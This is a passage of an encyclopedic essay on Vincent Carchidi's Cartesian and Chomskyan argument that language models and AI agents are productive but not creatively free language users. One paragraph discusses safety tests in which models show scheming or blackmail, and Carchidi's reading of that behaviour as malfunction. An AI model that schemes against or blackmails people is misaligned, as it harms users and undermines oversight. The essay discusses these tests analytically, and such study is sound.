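# Vincent Carchidi's Argument That Machines Lack Human-Like Minds

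## Carchidi, his essays and the language test they draw on

Vincent J. Carchidi is an analyst of technology and defence policy who also writes on cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Since at least 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not use language as a human mind does. His argument centres on how speakers relate to the situations in which they talk. It draws on a test for other minds that René Descartes published in 1637 and the linguist Noam Chomsky revived in the 1960s.

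Most of Carchidi's affiliations are in policy. The New Lines Institute, a think tank, describes him as a specialist in US-China technology competition and the Middle East, with non-resident posts at two other institutes and a background in cognitive science. An older profile at the Middle East Institute lists degrees in political science and philosophy and a job at the firm RAIN Defense+AI. It also includes an early essay on this subject, "Do Large Language Models Have Minds Like Ours?", which the online publication Towards AI ran on 31 March 2023.

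Carchidi's most detailed statement of the argument for scholars is *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, published in the journal Biolinguistics in October 2024. It is written for linguists and argues against researchers who treat LLMs as models, or even theories, of human language. In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, published in issue 168 of the magazine Philosophy Now (2025), Carchidi presents the argument to general readers and asks what it means for how people think of themselves. Philosophy Now later printed replies on its *Letters* pages. The most recent text, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, extends the argument to AI agents. It is an undated manuscript on the PhilArchive repository, labelled "under peer review", that cites web pages from as late as May 2026. Carchidi also writes a newsletter on Substack. No essay by him in the magazine Noema was found, so this account draws on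 the journal paper, the Philosophy Now essay and the manuscript.

### Descartes's language test

Descartes posed his problem within the mechanical philosophy of his century, which explained every natural phenomenon, including the human body, by its parts and the contact between them. Carchidi, drawing on the historian Jessica Riskin, adds that European churches had long housed mechanical angels, animals and people, in which worshippers saw a living, even divine, agency. During the Reformation, reformers came to regard such devices as matter without spirit. This left Descartes with a sharp line between machine and soul, and with the awkward question of how anyone could tell a person from a body that a craftsman had built with the right skeleton, veins and movements.

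Descartes's *Discourse on Method* (1637) offers two tests. One concerns whether a machine could act sensibly across all the situations of life. The other, which Carchidi uses, concerns speech. Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, even in response to things that act on its body, so that a touch in one place makes it ask what the visitor wants and a touch in another makes it cry out in pain. But he thought it could never vary its words so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", which he said even the dullest people can do.

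The test requires only ordinary conversation, not learning or wit. Passing it does not depend on working vocal organs either. Descartes observed that magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they think what they are saying, whereas people born deaf and mute usually invent signs to make themselves understood.

One of his followers, Géraud de Cordemoy, spelled out in 1668 what an observer should look for. In the passage that Carchidi quotes, Cordemoy would credit another body with a mind if its signs have no fixed connection to its state, if they agree with the signs he has made, if they give him new ideas that relate to what he already had in mind, and if its signs and his follow on from one another. A companion who hears of a plan to repaint the kitchen and remarks that the damp will only come through again supplies plenty of this evidence, whereas one who says "ouch"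 when pinched supplies none.

Descartes inferred a mind from this behaviour by elimination. A machine, as the period understood it, does what its parts and the things touching them make it do. Conversation seems to have no limit, and no one could see how a finite arrangement of parts might produce unlimited speech, let alone speech that suits each new remark. Descartes concluded that something besides mechanism must be at work, and he identified it as the rational soul. The philosopher Richard McDonough, on whom *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* relies heavily, restates the argument without the soul. He writes that for any machine, an "engineering story" about its insides must be enough to explain its output. For example, a guided missile swerves because data from the target has acted on it. The Cartesian claim is that no story of this kind can explain a conversation.

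An argument by elimination is only as good as its inventory of what machines can do, and Descartes took his from clockwork.

### The creative aspect of language use

Part of that inventory proved wrong in the 1930s. In "On Computable Numbers", the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine with a fixed structure that can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Finite means can therefore produce infinite output. In grammar, for example, a rule that lets one clause sit inside another turns "the key is lost" into "Ana said the key is lost", then "Tom doubts that Ana said the key is lost", and so on without end.

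Chomsky already had this result when he returned to the Cartesians in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). Descartes wrote very little about language, as Chomsky (2011) acknowledges in *Creative aspect of language use*, but his few remarks are important to his general view. From them Chomsky drew a description of everyday speech as at once stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate, which he called the creative aspect of language use. "Creative" here does not refer to artistic talent. Descartes had wanted a way to detect a soul, whereas for Chomsky, as Carchidi explains, the same behaviour shows an intellectual freedom unique to humans that any theory of language must take into account.

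Speech is *stimulus-free* when no identifiable stimulus, in the speaker's surroundings or internal state, controls it. A woman waiting for a bus in the rain may mention the rain to the person beside her, or talk about her sister's wedding, or keep quiet, and nothing at the bus stop determines which she does. Chomsky argued that speech is stimulus-free in a 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech as a set of responses controlled by stimuli. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", Skinner would identify the redness as the stimulus; if she says "chair", he would identify something else about the object. The stimulus can be identified only after she responds, so the theory cannot predict what she will say.

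Carchidi often treats "stimulus-free" and "uncaused" as interchangeable, but they mean different things. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?* he says that stimuli elicit utterances without causing them, and elsewhere in the same paper he calls the expression of thought "uncaused". In a footnote in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, he reports that Chomsky treats the two terms as synonyms. The fact that nobody can name a controlling stimulus in advance shows a limit on prediction, but it does not establish the metaphysical thesis that speech has no cause.

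*Unbounded* means that there is no fixed limit on the new sentences people can produce and understand. A father at bedtime tells his daughter that the hippopotamus has brought back Grandma's bicycle with a flat tyre. Neither of them has heard the sentence before, but she understands it and asks who will mend the tyre. Carchidi concedes that people rely heavily on stock phrases. The condition concerns what people are able to say, even if they often use phrases like "how are you".

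Speech is *appropriate* when it fits the situation and makes sense to other people. A man tells a colleague that he has failed his driving test and she answers, "My brother took it five times." His words did not force her to say this, and many other replies would have been suitable, but he sees at once why she said it. This condition is the hardest to define. Chomsky calls the relation obscure and describes it from the hearers' side: they recognise the remark as fitting, they might have reacted in a similar way, and the thoughts it evokes in them correspond to the speaker's. Following the philosopher James McGilvray, Carchidi adds that speech does not count as appropriate in this sense merely because it serves a set goal, a restriction he relies on heavily later in his argument.

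Each condition is easy to meet on its own. A yelp of pain suits the occasion but is bound to its stimulus. A program that strings dictionary words together at random can produce endless combinations that need not depend on its surroundings, but the result is gibberish. It is puzzling that human speech meets all the conditions at once, because neither circumstances nor chance seems to dictate what people say, yet other people routinely find it fitting.

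Computability theory helps with only one part of this. It shows how a finite brain could have an unbounded capacity for language. Generative linguistics, Chomsky's school, studies that capacity and calls it competence. Performance is what speakers do with the capacity on a given occasion, and why a person says this particular thing now "remains a mystery", in Chomsky's phrase. The manuscript's key distinction is similar. *Productivity* is the capacity to generate new, well-formed expressions, and *creativity* is the free and fitting use of that capacity. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* credits LLMs with productivity but denies that they have creativity.

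Splitting the problem opened half of Descartes's question to science, but it also weakened the Cartesian case, because it meant accepting that a mechanism can have the limitlessness that once looked like proof of a soul. The test now has to rest on the other half, how a being uses its language, for which generative linguistics has no theory.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing proposed a test of his own in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). A human interrogator converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the interrogator takes it for the human. Turing meant the test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that only a machine's self-directed expression could be evidence of conscious experience.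 Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. He called that solipsism, since the same standard would leave everyone unsure whether anyone else thinks.

The two tests are similar, and Carchidi notes evidence that Descartes influenced Turing. But Descartes wanted to establish whether a being has a certain property, and Chomsky compares Descartes's test to litmus paper, which shows whether a liquid is acid. Turing asked instead whether the conversation would be convincing, so a machine can win his game without revealing whether it has a mind. Carchidi also objects that the machine has no choice but to take part, so a stimulus controls it throughout, and the game does not test for this. He therefore does not think that a clean pass, such as the one Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing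 Test* (2025), amounts to passing Descartes's test.

That seems right about what each test measures, but Turing's has a large practical advantage because it comes with a procedure and a score. There is no objective test for speech that is both appropriate and free of controlling stimuli, so an observer has to judge whether a machine produces it. Carchidi admits that the search for such speech becomes "nearly self-defeating" when a human has to set up the situation and direct the machine before it produces anything to examine.

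### How a large language model produces text

An LLM operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and have it repeatedly predict the next token from the ones before. After each prediction, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a statistical model of how text continues. Given "The kettle is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a high one for "boiling" and a very low one for "parliament". The system selects one token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, building a reply token by token. Developers often leave some room for chance in the selection, so the system doesn't always pick the most likely token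 and the same question can produce different answers.

A model's prompt is the text or other input it responds to. After the first stage of training, a model continues the prompt, and may well follow a question with more questions. To make a chatbot, developers place the model inside software that manages the turns of the dialogue, and they train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model still produces text one token at a time.

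An AI agent runs a model in a longer loop, in which it takes many steps and uses tools to pursue a goal. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* uses the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. After the user types an instruction, the system gathers context from the user's files, takes an action such as editing code or running a test, and checks the result, repeating the cycle as needed. The user may add nothing more before the work is finished, and some agents also draw on other data around them to anticipate what the user wants. The manuscript discusses agents in a separate section because many actions and much time can separate an agent's output from the user's prompt, making the connection harder to identify than with a chatbot's reply.

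## The argument from how people use language

Put as numbered steps, the argument that Carchidi makes in *Creative Minds Like Ours?* runs as follows:

1. In ordinary conversation, people use language in a way that is stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate, all at the same time.
2. Only something that uses language in this way is a language user in the sense that a human being is.
3. Everything an LLM produces is tied to an input that an observer can identify.
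4. An LLM's output is appropriate only in that it serves ends that people have set.
5. An LLM therefore does not meet all the conditions together, and it is not a language user in the human sense.

The second step is a definition. Someone who uses "language user" more loosely can reject it without disputing any fact about LLMs.

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* has much the same premises as the journal paper, but Carchidi supports them differently and draws another conclusion. In the journal paper, he relies partly on evidence that models handle language badly. In the manuscript, he concludes that LLMs are productive without being creative, and his argument no longer depends on their failing at anything. He writes that a model's relation to its input would be the same even if the model in some sense understood that its answer was correct. Better models therefore wouldn't undermine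 the argument, but this also means that no transcript, however good, could count as evidence against it.

The summary above Carchidi's essay in Philosophy Now is broader than either paper because it contrasts human minds with computers in general. In the journal paper, he accepts that silicon might in principle support the same ability.

### The conditions applied to a model

Carchidi argues that LLMs are not stimulus-free because a model given an input will produce a likely continuation of it. The model will not withhold output, change how it generates tokens or start a conversation unless it has instructions to do so. A developer can set the software to pick the second or third most likely token occasionally, but that setting is another instruction. He also thinks that freedom does not emerge from a larger model or from the extra software around a chatbot.

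Carchidi accepts that LLMs plausibly produce unbounded language in a weak sense, but doubts that they do in a strong sense. In the weak sense, language is unbounded if its words can combine in unlimited ways, whether or not the producer understands the result. He cites a 2023 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues that found new syntactic structures in text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the strong sense, unbounded language is a general instrument of thought and self-expression. His doubts about this draw on the linguistics literature of the time. For example, models gave unstable judgements about which sentences are grammatical, and they "hallucinated", producing fluent falsehoods. He takes the hallucinations as a sign that models pair form with meaning poorly, though people also say false things in good grammar. This part of the journal paper is the most exposed to improvements in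 the technology. In the manuscript, he treats comprehension and reliability as irrelevant.

Carchidi also grants that chatbots are appropriate in a functional sense. In his terms, a model either functions or malfunctions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to bring a model's output into line with what users expect and developers permit, and the appropriateness of the output serves that aim. He argues that the need for this training shows that a model without it could not use language appropriately. In the manuscript, he extends this account to successive generations of models. OpenAI described GPT-2 as far from usable in practice, whereas GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. He attributes the improvement to people repeatedly selecting for appropriate outputs.

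Explaining where the fit comes from doesn't settle what kind of fit it is. A child learns what to say at a funeral partly from her parents' approval and correction, and nobody concludes that her condolences at forty are merely functional. Under McGilvray's restriction, serving a goal is not enough to make a reply appropriate, but it doesn't make the reply inappropriate either, so something else has to disqualify the chatbot. Carchidi's reason is that the stimulus causes the chatbot's reply, whereas a person's reply is only related to the stimulus, which is the charge of stimulus control again. Strong unboundedness also depends on that charge, because Carchidi describes the instrument of thought as "uncaused". Almost the whole argument therefore depends on whether stimuli control models in a way that they do not control people.

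### Productive but not inclined

Carchidi thinks that debates about creative machines go wrong by treating productivity, the power to generate new structures, as the whole of creativity. When someone points to a new and correct output, such as a mathematical proof, anyone who still thinks something is missing has to dispute the proof's quality. Carchidi can accept that the proof is excellent, because creativity in his sense concerns how the producer relates to its surroundings. A model that produced a proof did so because someone had set it to work on the problem.

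Carchidi can therefore accept that models will keep improving and may have large effects on society. He notes that a capacity tied to its inputs can be very useful because it behaves mechanically.

Carchidi borrows the terms "impel" and "incline" from Chomsky to describe how circumstances relate to behavior. Chomsky wrote in 2017 that circumstances can impel a machine to act but cannot incline it, and that the opposite is often true of people. A man who smells fresh bread may be inclined to buy a loaf and still walk past the bakery, whereas a vending machine has no choice once a coin is in the slot. People are sometimes impelled too, as when they sneeze or flinch, but Chomsky claims that this is seldom true of talking. Carchidi follows McGilvray in holding that a mind that is creative in this sense has free will, which is a much larger claim than the term "stimulus-free" suggests.

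Carchidi applies the distinction to safety tests in which researchers look for "scheming" or blackmail by models. He argues that such behaviour is a function of the test the researchers built, rather than a sign that the model is inclined to act against its instructions, and that the researchers are describing a malfunctioning system in the language of intentions. That description may be right, but a user blackmailed by a malfunctioning system has much the same problem as one blackmailed by a system with intentions.

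### A remark about a painting

Skinner had suggested that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Reviewing Skinner's work in 1959, Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or might have asked whether his companion remembered last summer's camping trip. The companion would understand any of these. As with the red chair, Skinner could name a controlling property only after hearing the remark, and for the camping trip he would have to find it in the speaker's memory rather than in the painting. Carchidi cites McGilvray, who says that tracing a remark back to a stimulus in this way interprets an event as part of a pattern and is not a serious causal explanation.

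Suppose someone uploads a photograph of the painting to a chatbot and asks for its opinion. The chatbot might date the picture on one run and praise the light on another. Carchidi argues that, even before seeing the reply, we know the upload and the question triggered it, whatever the picture shows and whatever the user's mood. They were bound to produce some output, whereas the visitor in the gallery could have just shrugged.

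The contrast is greater when there is no prompt. A woman left alone with the painting may mutter that it is crooked, or stop looking and plan her supper, whereas a model with the photograph in storage produces nothing until it receives a request.

But people have no state quite like that. A waking person always receives light, sound and signals from her own body, and a developer can give a model something similar by connecting it to a camera. Carchidi counts the camera's data as another identifiable stimulus. If that data counts, the woman in the gallery also receives many stimuli, and the question is whether they control what she says.

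The comparison also applies different standards to people and models. Chomsky objected to Skinner that nobody could predict which remark the visitor would make, whereas Carchidi claims only that anybody can predict that the model will produce one. A user can't tell from the prompt whether the reply will mention the light or the frame, so by Chomsky's standard the prompt is a poor guide as well. An engineer with the model's parameters, the full input and the random numbers used in sampling could in principle reproduce the reply token by token. This is the "engineering story" that McDonough says must exist for any machine, and no one has anything like it for a person. That difference is real, but it concerns what people can explain about the internal workings of each, while Skinner's stimuli were supposed to be in the speaker's surroundings.

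Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, offers a more careful version of the claim about people. People can talk about elephants when there are none nearby, or about a book of Lorca's poems while looking at elephants on an African plain. Asoulin first says that nothing in the surroundings caused such remarks, under any notion of causality, but then makes a weaker claim, which is the one the argument needs. Speech may well be correlated with its surroundings, whether or not they cause it, but the correlations are not a fruitful subject for a science of language, because contexts vary enormously and nobody is likely to be able to list the circumstances that a given sentence suits. On this view, linguists can study the mechanisms that make speech possible but may never explain how people use them.

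### Models as theories of language

Carchidi uses this division between mechanism and use in a second argument, about whether LLMs can serve as theories of human language. His main opponent is the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who argued in 2023 that they can, and that they refute Chomsky's approach. Piantadosi compares language to a stock market, where traders follow simple rules but their decisions add up to patterns that no one could have predicted by reading the rules. He thinks the way to study such a system is to simulate it, and that LLMs simulate language well without Chomsky's separation of competence from performance.

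Carchidi replies that Piantadosi has skipped a step. Text is a record of performance, and it reflects the writer's aims and circumstances as well as her grammar. Chomsky's school deliberately sets those aims and circumstances aside, following a method it traces to Galileo, who simplified natural phenomena to isolate what stays constant in them. Linguists in this school do so because they judge that science can explain the capacity for language but not its free use. Anyone who offers a theory of usage as a whole must either explain free use or give a reason for leaving it out, and Carchidi finds neither in an LLM. He also cites differences between how LLMs and humans learn. Roni Katzir, for instance, argued that LLMs do not separate how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical.

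In his June 2026 newsletter post *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, Carchidi complains mainly about the state of debates over LLMs. One of his examples is the gap between copying a behaviour and explaining it. Even if LLMs acquire language, he writes, someone still has to show why a system that reproduces certain outputs explains how a child comes to produce them. Some researchers treat LLMs as an "existence proof" that exposure to language is enough to learn its grammar. He rejects this because it assumes that training on data is comparable to an infant's learning. He also faults generative linguists, his own side, for failing to spell out what computational models are useful for.

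The point about copying seems right. The complaint about free use is weaker because, as Carchidi acknowledges, generative linguistics does not explain free use either. It does have the advantage of giving a reason for the omission, but a researcher could use the same reason to present an LLM as a model of competence alone. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues come close to this in a 2024 paper, where they argue that LLMs have much knowledge of linguistic form but cannot use it in real situations. Carchidi objects that they treat real-world use as something a better design could supply, without considering that it is free.

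Even if either side succeeded here, that would not settle whether an LLM uses language as people do. Carchidi himself notes that a machine might reproduce creative language use by means very different from those people use.

### What another kind of machine would need

Carchidi sketches those means in the journal paper. Unboundedness is the easy part, since computability theory already shows how a finite system can have it. For stimulus-freedom, he follows McGilvray in asking for a language faculty that works with its own resources, responds to prompting from inside the mind and passes its results to other mental systems. He thinks such a faculty could be computational, though developers would probably have to build its modules deliberately and abandon the transformer, the design behind current LLMs.

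The linguist Mark Baker argues that judging whether a remark is appropriate requires abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If someone in a gallery mentions a camping trip, their companion has to work out what might have brought it to mind, perhaps a lake in the painting, and no rule of syntax will help. Baker suspects that such inference is beyond computation. Carchidi is less definite. He says that researchers have made progress in representing abduction but lack efficient methods for carrying it out.

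Baker also argues that the ability is probably innate. To learn it, a child would have to discover how to stop being an automaton, and no one can say what information would teach her that. Carchidi draws on this argument too. He adds that even if each component were computable, combining them might not yield free speech, because scientists separated them for convenience. He does not see how a computation could direct itself beyond the bounds of its input.

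### Human speech also has causes

Carchidi quotes the philosopher Georges Rey, who holds that human behaviour is as "compelled" as the motions of any machine. The speaker's question about the camping trip arose from his memories, and activity in his brain preceded the movement of his lips. If that counts as compulsion, people are compelled just as models are.

In the manuscript, Carchidi first replies that the objection assumes what is in dispute, namely that all behaviour has sufficient causes in past states. He then considers the suggestion that speech, like the movement of leaves in the wind, merely has too many causes for anyone to trace. He replies that such complexity might explain why speech is unpredictable, but not why the words suit the listener. Some neuroscientists propose a wider idea of causation that includes what brain states mean to the organism. Carchidi thinks this describes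 a person using language without explaining how she does it. He says that nobody has an explanation and that one might not fit present ideas of cause, but he does not claim that one is impossible.

The reply about complexity has some force, since falling leaves do not arrange themselves into sentences. But LLMs do not support it well. Their output usually suits the occasion, and Carchidi himself insists that the process behind it is entirely causal, so a causal process can produce appropriate language. He can answer that the output is only functionally appropriate, but his reason for saying so was that the process is causal.

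The lack of a causal explanation may instead reflect how little anyone knew about the underlying mechanisms. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, describes a "near complete bewilderment" about abilities such as open-ended language use, and contends that LLMs are starting to change that. Asoulin's weaker claim still holds, because it concerns what a science of language can usefully study, but it does not show that human speech lacks the kind of causes that a model's output has.

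### Random sampling makes output unpredictable

One objection is that the prompt may not control the replies, since the same prompt can produce different ones. Carchidi's wording invites this objection, because he writes in the manuscript that an LLM "deterministically generates" its output and soon afterwards discusses output that is indeterminate. The two descriptions fit different stages of the process. The model calculates the probabilities deterministically, then usually selects a token by a random draw.

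Carchidi answers in the journal paper that chance is not freedom. The developer has decided that the model will choose its output partly at random and how much that output can vary, and every input is still followed by an output. This seems correct as far as it goes. A man who flips a coin to decide what to say about the painting speaks no more freely than one who simply says it, and random events in his neurons would not make him freer either. The model does not weigh a token's high probability and decide against choosing it, though that probability may resemble an inclination.

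The puzzle, though, is that a speaker seems to have "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way, as the philosopher John Collins, whom Carchidi quotes, puts it. A model asked about the painting ten times may also give ten different but sensible replies, and the prompt does not fix which one appears. Carchidi anticipates this. He requires that observers find the behaviour fitting without treating the machine as an extension of themselves, and he thinks that LLMs fail this requirement because people shaped them to meet human purposes. His answer thus depends on how the model was made, which a listener cannot tell from the reply.

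### Nobody can observe the absence of a stimulus

A "stimulus-free" remark is one that no stimulus prompted, but failing to find a stimulus does not prove that there was none. If a stranger on a train suddenly mentions elephants, she may have seen one on a poster that her neighbour missed. An observer who knows nothing about her day can't tell whether something prompted the remark.

Carchidi concedes part of this when he calls the search for creativity nearly self-defeating in a machine that a human has to start. He can imagine a machine that acts without prompts or repeated human correction, and he thinks the search would make more sense there. But neither of his papers contains a procedure for ruling out a hidden stimulus in a machine or a person.

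Asoulin notes that people assume what others say is relevant, and when a remark does not fit, they interpret it in a way that makes it fit. A listener may therefore find a machine's stray remark apt because he connected it to the conversation himself. He does the same with his friends' remarks, so his sense that a remark fits is uncertain evidence about the person or machine that made it.

Carchidi avoids the difficulty in the case of LLMs because he already knows how they work. In Descartes's test, the observer could not see inside the being and had to judge it by its conversation. Carchidi bases his verdict on how LLMs are built, and he would reach it without reading any of their output.

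## What experiments and AI systems show

Carchidi bases his conclusion on how LLMs work, so no experiment on their output can directly overturn it. Experiments do provide evidence about two related claims: that models only recombine what people have written, and that they learn language differently from any child. Systems in use have since raised harder questions, because some models now solve open mathematical problems and some agents keep working long after the last human request.

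### Children and models choosing tools

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik gave children aged three to seven, adults and several LLMs a series of problems about tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, by choosing a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is little help with a circle, though people associate it with compasses. The teapot works better because its base can be traced, even though it seems out of place.

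The researchers asked two kinds of question. The first was which object goes best with the usual tool, which a person can answer from familiar associations. Children gave the expected answer 88% of the time and adults 84%, and the models came close. The second was which object would do the job. Children chose correctly 85% of the time and adults 95%, while the models ranged from about 8% to about 75%.

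Yiu and her co-authors concluded that learning from huge amounts of text and images may not be enough for the kind of innovation small children manage. The average scores fit that conclusion, but the best model's score fits it less well. That model, trained largely on text, scored 75%, only ten points below the children, while guessing among three objects would give about 33%. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer ones. Repeating the test today would require new problems, because current models may have been trained on the published ones.

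The study also provides little evidence about whether models are stimulus-free, because the experimenter chose the topic and required an answer. A four-year-old who ignored the teapot and talked about her grandmother's kitchen would have scored zero, even though her behavior would have been closer to what interests Carchidi.

### Languages that no one could speak

Chomsky has argued that LLMs reveal nothing about human language because they would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as a real one. Julie Kallini, Isabel Papadimitriou, Richard Futrell and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They rewrote about 100 million words of English according to artificial rules. Some rules shuffled or reversed the words of each sentence. One set moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to exactly four words after the verb. Linguists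 regard that last kind of rule as impossible because human grammars work on phrases and do not count words.

The researchers then trained a separate small model, of the GPT-2 design, on each version and measured its perplexity on text it had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

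A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently and had the most trouble with random shuffles. They did better on the counting rule than on the shuffles, but still worse than on a control version with the marker right beside the verb. If Chomsky was right, perplexity should have fallen about as fast for every version.

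Later studies differ on how far this generalises. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in twelve languages. They found that the small GPT-2 model could mostly distinguish a real language from its own impossible versions, but it did not cleanly separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2025) tested a wider set of languages and alterations in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily.

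Perplexity is also an awkward measure for this purpose. Shuffling a sentence removes information that neighbouring words provide about each other, so any system that predicts words from their neighbours will do worse, whether or not it shares a bias with children. The counting rules are a better test because they leave most of the sentence intact, and the original effect was smaller for those rules.

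Carchidi's case against LLMs as theories of language relies partly on differences between how models and children learn. That part of his case has good support if Ziv and colleagues are right, but if Kallini and colleagues are right, one of the standard differences is weaker than Chomsky supposed. Neither result affects the claim about free use, since a model could have exactly a child's bias towards natural grammars and still produce language only in response to a prompt.

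### Whose intelligence solved the problem

When a model produces something impressive, the person using it may have supplied much of the intelligence. Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues (2025) make this point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare LLMs to print, markets and library catalogues, which let people draw on what others know. They argue that models depend on human ratings during training and on users who know enough to ask good questions. Someone who gets help with a job application, they say, is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

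Voss and Jovanović (2023) make an older version of the complaint, about programmers, in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. They distinguish external intelligence, which developers put into a system to solve a particular problem, from internal intelligence, which lets a system acquire new knowledge and skills on its own. In what they call the "Narrow AI trap", a team under pressure to beat a benchmark uses its own ingenuity to get the score and leaves the system no better at solving problems. They thought LLMs extremely unlikely to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI) with minor enhancements, because the models reasoned poorly and did not keep learning after training. They favour a different design and had proposed a version of it themselves.

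The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objects that nobody programs LLMs for specific tasks and that they generalise from examples as people do (essay quoted in Downes, 2026, *Descartes drew a line between humans and machines. AI is blurring it*). His objection answers the point about programmers better than the point about users. Testing the point about users would require removing the expert's help and seeing whether the model still succeeded.

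Open mathematical problems come close to such a test, because no expert can supply the answer. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* cites two examples from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth reacted with "Shock!" when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved another conjecture. The manuscript also mentions that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is weaker evidence here, because the people who set Olympiad problems already have solutions.

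After this, it is hard to maintain that the prompter's intelligence is what solves the problem. People can choose the problem and check the answer, but no prompter could have told the model how to disprove Erdős's conjecture, because nobody knew how. Voss and Jovanović's objection about reasoning is also much weaker now, though their objection about learning after training is a separate matter.

### Choosing a method and choosing a subject

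Finding a method without help is different from deciding what to think about. A doctoral student who proves a theorem her supervisor assigned has found a method. If she drops the theorem halfway because a question about knots has started to bother her, she has decided for herself what to think about. The mathematical results are evidence that models can find methods without help, but not that they can decide what to think about, because people posed the problems and set the models to work on them.

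In *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, Carchidi relies on this difference when he discusses the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. He accepts the disproof as novel and correct, and classes it as productivity. He supposes that the developers ran the model several times and that the input determined each run. A successful run and a failed one would then be related to their inputs in the same way, and only the people who checked them would have given one a special status.

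The last part of this is weaker evidence than it seems. A mathematician's failed and successful attempts may also come from the same habits of thought, and other people also decide which one to publish. If anything distinguishes her, it is that she could have worked on something else. The question about freedom therefore has to be asked about systems that have some room to choose what they work on.

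### Agents that act without a fresh prompt

A chatbot responds when it receives a message, whereas an agent may act hours after its last instruction. Some researchers treat this as a difference in kind. A survey by Plaat and colleagues, which Carchidi cites, describes models as passive and agents as having "a degree of autonomy". Carchidi responds by citing Liu and colleagues' catalogue of eighteen agent designs, which includes agents that criticise their own plans, groups of agents that vote, and agents that try to anticipate their users' goals. He observes in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* that in every design the agent serves identifiable human goals and its actions remain linked to its inputs, even after a delay.

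Simple cases fit this description well. Some companion robots for older people greet someone when a camera detects them moving. The movement is a stimulus that anyone can name in advance.

Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a harder case. It had more than 120,000 posts within days, and the agents discussed forming unions and starting a religion called Crustafarianism. Carchidi replies that a human has to register each agent and direct it to post on particular subjects. A function called a "heartbeat" then periodically prompts the agent to take part. He concludes that the posts depend on identifiable inputs and are appropriate only in the sense that they simulate human social media well.

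The heartbeat explains when an agent posts, but not why the post is about religion. Similarly, if a man's alarm wakes him at seven and he complains about his brother at breakfast, the alarm isn't the stimulus for the complaint. What the agent has read is a better candidate for the stimulus, but that may include hundreds of posts by other agents. To find the one responsible, an observer would probably have to read the new post first and then look for something that resembled it. Chomsky objected to this procedure when Skinner used it on people.

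Agents also weaken Carchidi's claim that an output invariably follows an input. A developer can let an agent check its messages and do nothing, so an outsider can't predict whether it will post. Carchidi allows for this by saying that outputs follow inputs "unless programmed otherwise", and he regards such programming as further proof of control. But if an agent's silence always counts as programmed and its posts always count as triggered, nothing it does could count as evidence against his view.

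On the other hand, the agent's operator can record everything that enters the system. If the operator turns off the heartbeat and sends no messages, the agent will never post again, whereas the man at breakfast will complain without an alarm to prompt him. Humans also direct more of what happens on Moltbook than a reader would guess from the stranger posts, and an agent that discusses religion because its owner told it to did not choose the subject itself.

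Suppose, though, that the owner told the agent only to write about anything it liked. A teacher who sets an essay on any subject causes her pupils to write, but most people would still say that each pupil chose the subject. Carchidi could reply that a pupil can refuse, or hand in a drawing instead. Some agents can also decline tasks, and the question is again whether a refusal that comes from training is the agent's own.

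Whether current AI agents are "stimulus-free" depends on what the term means. If it means that activity can begin with no external input at all, current agents do not meet the condition, and it is unclear how anyone would show that people do. If it means that nobody could name a controlling stimulus before hearing the remark, some agents probably meet the condition in what they say, and a few probably meet it in whether they speak. Carchidi must use the first meaning to exclude agents, but Chomsky's evidence about people supports only the second.

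Starting an agent from a random input would not show that it has a human-like mind. As with random sampling, Carchidi replies that chance is not enough, because the agent's actions would have to be apt as well as detached from their surroundings. The Moltbook agents are more interesting than a randomly started agent because their posts were often apt enough to draw replies from other participants, even if those participants were also machines.

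### What follows for AGI

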